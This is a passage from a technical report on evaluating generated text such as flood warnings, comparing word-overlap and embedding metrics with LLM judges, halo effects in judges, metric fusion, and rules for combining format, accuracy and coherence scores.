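| ROUGE | words | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MoverScore | embeddings | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| METEOR | words, including synonyms | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | words | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | embeddings | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Sentence embeddings | whole sentences | 0.28 | not given |

METEOR and BLEU agree with the judge better than BERTScore does on single answers, but BERTScore agrees better on the ranking of systems. The order in the last column is uncertain because, with 12 systems, the 95% interval is about 0.62 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.88 and about 0.09 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.63.

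Word overlap works well for German legal answers because they have a prescribed structure and cite the same statutes, so good answers share much of their wording. Situation reports vary more, and ROUGE-L did not track completeness in Kumar's study.

The judge also saw the expert's solution, so it might have rewarded answers just for resembling it. Nagl and colleagues checked this on 45 solutions that people had graded without knowing who or what wrote them. METEOR had a correlation of 0.72 with the people's average mark. The judge tended to give answers with high overlap lower marks than people did, the opposite of what a preference for the expert's wording would produce.

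LLM judges can also agree because they are similar. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, three judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness. This shows that LLM judging gives stable results, but not that a different method would confirm them.

### One impression, several marks

People who rate others often let a general impression influence their marks for separate qualities, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found signs of it in GPT-3.5 in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* The model's marks for four qualities of news summaries correlated more strongly with one another than experts' marks did.

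A correlation between qualities doesn't prove confusion, because a good writer may be fluent, coherent and accurate at once. Hu and colleagues therefore altered 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, each meant to damage one quality, and compared the marks before and after. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average marks fell on a five-point scale:

| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Agreement with the source |
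|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Wrong connecting words | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |

A false fact lowered the mark for grammar almost as much as it lowered the mark for agreement with the source. The two changes that damaged coherence hardly affected the coherence mark. A judge like this would mark the flood warning down for coherence because of the false 4.6 m peak, even though that figure conflicts with nothing else in the message.

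Longer definitions of the criteria changed the marks very little, and telling the judge to consider only the given criterion led to small, inconsistent improvements. GPT-4 detected real damage more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was also more likely to change the other marks.

These models are now old, but later judges have shown related problems. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that popular judges marked on a benchmark of chatbot answers. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to give similar marks across a rubric "criteria entanglement bias". In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one small model gave high marks to any Thai bar-exam essay with the right final answer, however poor its reasoning.

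Trained people show the halo effect too, and perhaps more strongly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied judges' marks for school essays and measured the correlation between sub-scores that remained after adjusting for the quality of the essay and the strictness of the judge. On two sets of essays with the same criteria for everyone, the results were:

| Essays | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two trained people |
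|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

An earlier comparison in the same study found the opposite, though it used different essays for judges and people. Sunkavalli therefore regards the question as open. Either way, human marks are an imperfect standard for how independent the three properties should be.

Asking for each score in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16 in Sunkavalli's test, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time in its main runs to reduce halo.

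*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how verdicts change when a judge sees all the criteria together instead of separately. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. The second figure is low mostly because it requires every criterion in a conversation to match. If verdicts changed independently, ten criteria would all match in 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 30% of cases.

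A judge's marks can also look independent because they hardly respond to anything. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) altered either only the style of a text or what it claimed. On a scale up to 1, seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their marks steady when only the style changed, but 0.319 for changing them when the claim changed. They often detected that a claim had become broader but missed that it had become more certain, for example when "may peak at 4.9 m" became "will peak at 4.9 m".

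### Errors that lower two scores

Some overlap between scores is real. The 22:00 deadline in the flood warning is a false fact and also conflicts with the peak at 21:00, so it should lower both information accuracy and logical coherence. Correcting one fault at a time shows which scores depend on it:

| Version of the warning | Information (F1) | Coherence (rules that hold) |
|---|---|---|
| As generated | 0.67 | 0.67 |
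| Deadline corrected to 19:00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Peak corrected to 4.9 m | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mill Lane added | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The same test can separate real overlap from a halo effect. A judge is working properly if its coherence mark rises when someone corrects the deadline, but it is mixing the properties if the mark rises when someone corrects only the peak. The two cases look alike in a table of correlations, so a correlation of 0.40 between the code scores for information and coherence needn't be a flaw.

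### Combining measures of one property

Averaging several measures of the same property can cancel some of their errors. Suppose two measures each have a correlation r with people's marks and a correlation c with each other. After putting both on the same scale, their average has this correlation with people:

r × √(2 / (1 + c))

If r is 0.60, the average of the two measures reaches 0.74 when c is 0.30 but only 0.62 when c is 0.90. Two measures that agree almost perfectly make the same mistakes, so the second adds little.

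Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, tried this with metrics for whether an answer or summary is faithful to a reference. They used word overlap, embeddings, exact matching, LLM judges, and comparisons of graphs that represent the people, things and relations in each text. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the texts, and people rated 100 per domain. A learning program then worked out how much weight each metric deserved, and the researchers tested the fused score on texts the program had not seen:

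| Domain | Best single metric | Fused score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 | 0.005 |
| Questions with long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 | 0.136 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.046 |
| Summaries of a dialogue | 0.578 | 0.581 | 0.003 |

Only the gain on long answers is large, and it is uncertain. If the held-out part contained 30 answers, a correlation of 0.795 would have a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.90, which includes 0.659. The single-metric figures also seem to come from all the rated texts, so the two figures in each pair in the table may be based on different texts.

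Surprisingly, graph comparisons received 43% of the weight for dialogue summaries, although none of them alone had a correlation above 0.17 with human ratings. A weak metric can help if its errors differ from those of the other metrics, but a program that learns from at most 100 ratings can also fit noise. Oliva and colleagues report that a 2021 study of generated code tried several combinations of metrics and found none satisfactory.

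Malin and colleagues also compared two ways of combining a judge's marks for each point of a summary into one score. The average mark correlated at 0.578 with people's marks, and the lowest mark at 0.573. This comparison favours the average, because people's marks were themselves averages over the points. The lowest mark is therefore a serious alternative, especially for a warning, where one false instruction can outweigh several correct figures.

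### Combining the three properties

A program can learn from people's ratings how to weight several measures of information accuracy, because those measures are all meant to assess the same thing. But how much a format error should count compared with a false deadline depends on who uses the message and what happens if it is wrong.

The flood warning scores 1 for format, 0.67 for information and 0.67 for coherence. Suppose a second version contains the same facts but writes the river level as "4.2 m", so it fails the schema. A lenient parser can still read the values, so only the format score changes, from 1 to 0. Four common rules give these totals:

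| Rule | Calculation | Valid warning | Invalid warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the scores / 3 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Product | format × information × coherence | 0.44 | 0 |
| Gated mean | the mean, or 0 if the format fails | 0.78 | 0 |
| All perfect | 1 if every score is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0.44 can therefore describe either a message that satisfies its schema or one that doesn't, depending on the rule.

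The mean is suitable for comparing versions of a system during development, because an improvement in any score raises it. But a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. A warning with perfect scores for format and coherence but an information score of 0.40 has a mean of 0.80, higher than the flood warning's 0.78.

Weights determine how much a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. Nagl and colleagues' judge gives 90 of its 100 points to seven of its ten dimensions and passes any answer with at least 50. Leaving out the other three dimensions doesn't change the ranking of the systems. Such weights make sense for legal answers because a person reading one can overlook a formal error. If a program has to read the message, a judge with the same weights would pass records that the program cannot open.

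Multiplying the scores suits cases in which every property is necessary, since a low score in one pulls down the total. The product ranks the flood warning (0.44) above the smooth but false one (0.40). Products shrink as the number of properties grows, so some scorers take the geometric mean, which for the flood warning is the cube root of 0.44, or 0.76. Like the product, the geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero.

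The product also magnifies double counting. Correcting the deadline raises it from 0.44 to 0.80, while correcting the peak raises it to only 0.53 and adding Mill Lane to 0.50. The deadline deserves a high weight, but it has one here only because someone happened to write a rule that mentions it. Omitting Mill Lane could be just as dangerous to the people who live there. A team can avoid such accidental weights by listing the faults, counting each one once in the total, and choosing its weight deliberately.

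Gating suits requirements a message must meet to be usable, such as valid JSON for a program that rejects anything else. It doesn't suit messages that a person will read anyway. Gating also mixes form and content in one score, so a system that learns to close its brackets appears more accurate even if its content hasn't improved. Reporting the pass rate and the ungated scores next to the gated one avoids this confusion.

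Requiring a message to be perfect makes sense when deciding whether to send one short warning. A situation report of several pages would almost never pass, so for these reports the rule should cover only critical items, such as the places at risk and the number of deaths. The checks also need to be very accurate. If a message must pass eight checks and each independently rejects 5% of perfect messages by mistake, only about 66% of perfect messages (0.95⁸) get through.

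Setting a pass mark on an LLM judge's score is therefore risky. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a pass mark applied to judge scores lets through more responses than the same pass mark applied to correct labels, and recommends measuring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each checklist item.

Strict judges cause the opposite problem. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays in Sunkavalli's study passed under the human reference but failed under one judge. Adjusting that judge's marks with 100 human-rated essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed wrongly. A judge's strictness can also change when the provider updates the model. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points, so a pass mark chosen for one version may be wrong for the next.
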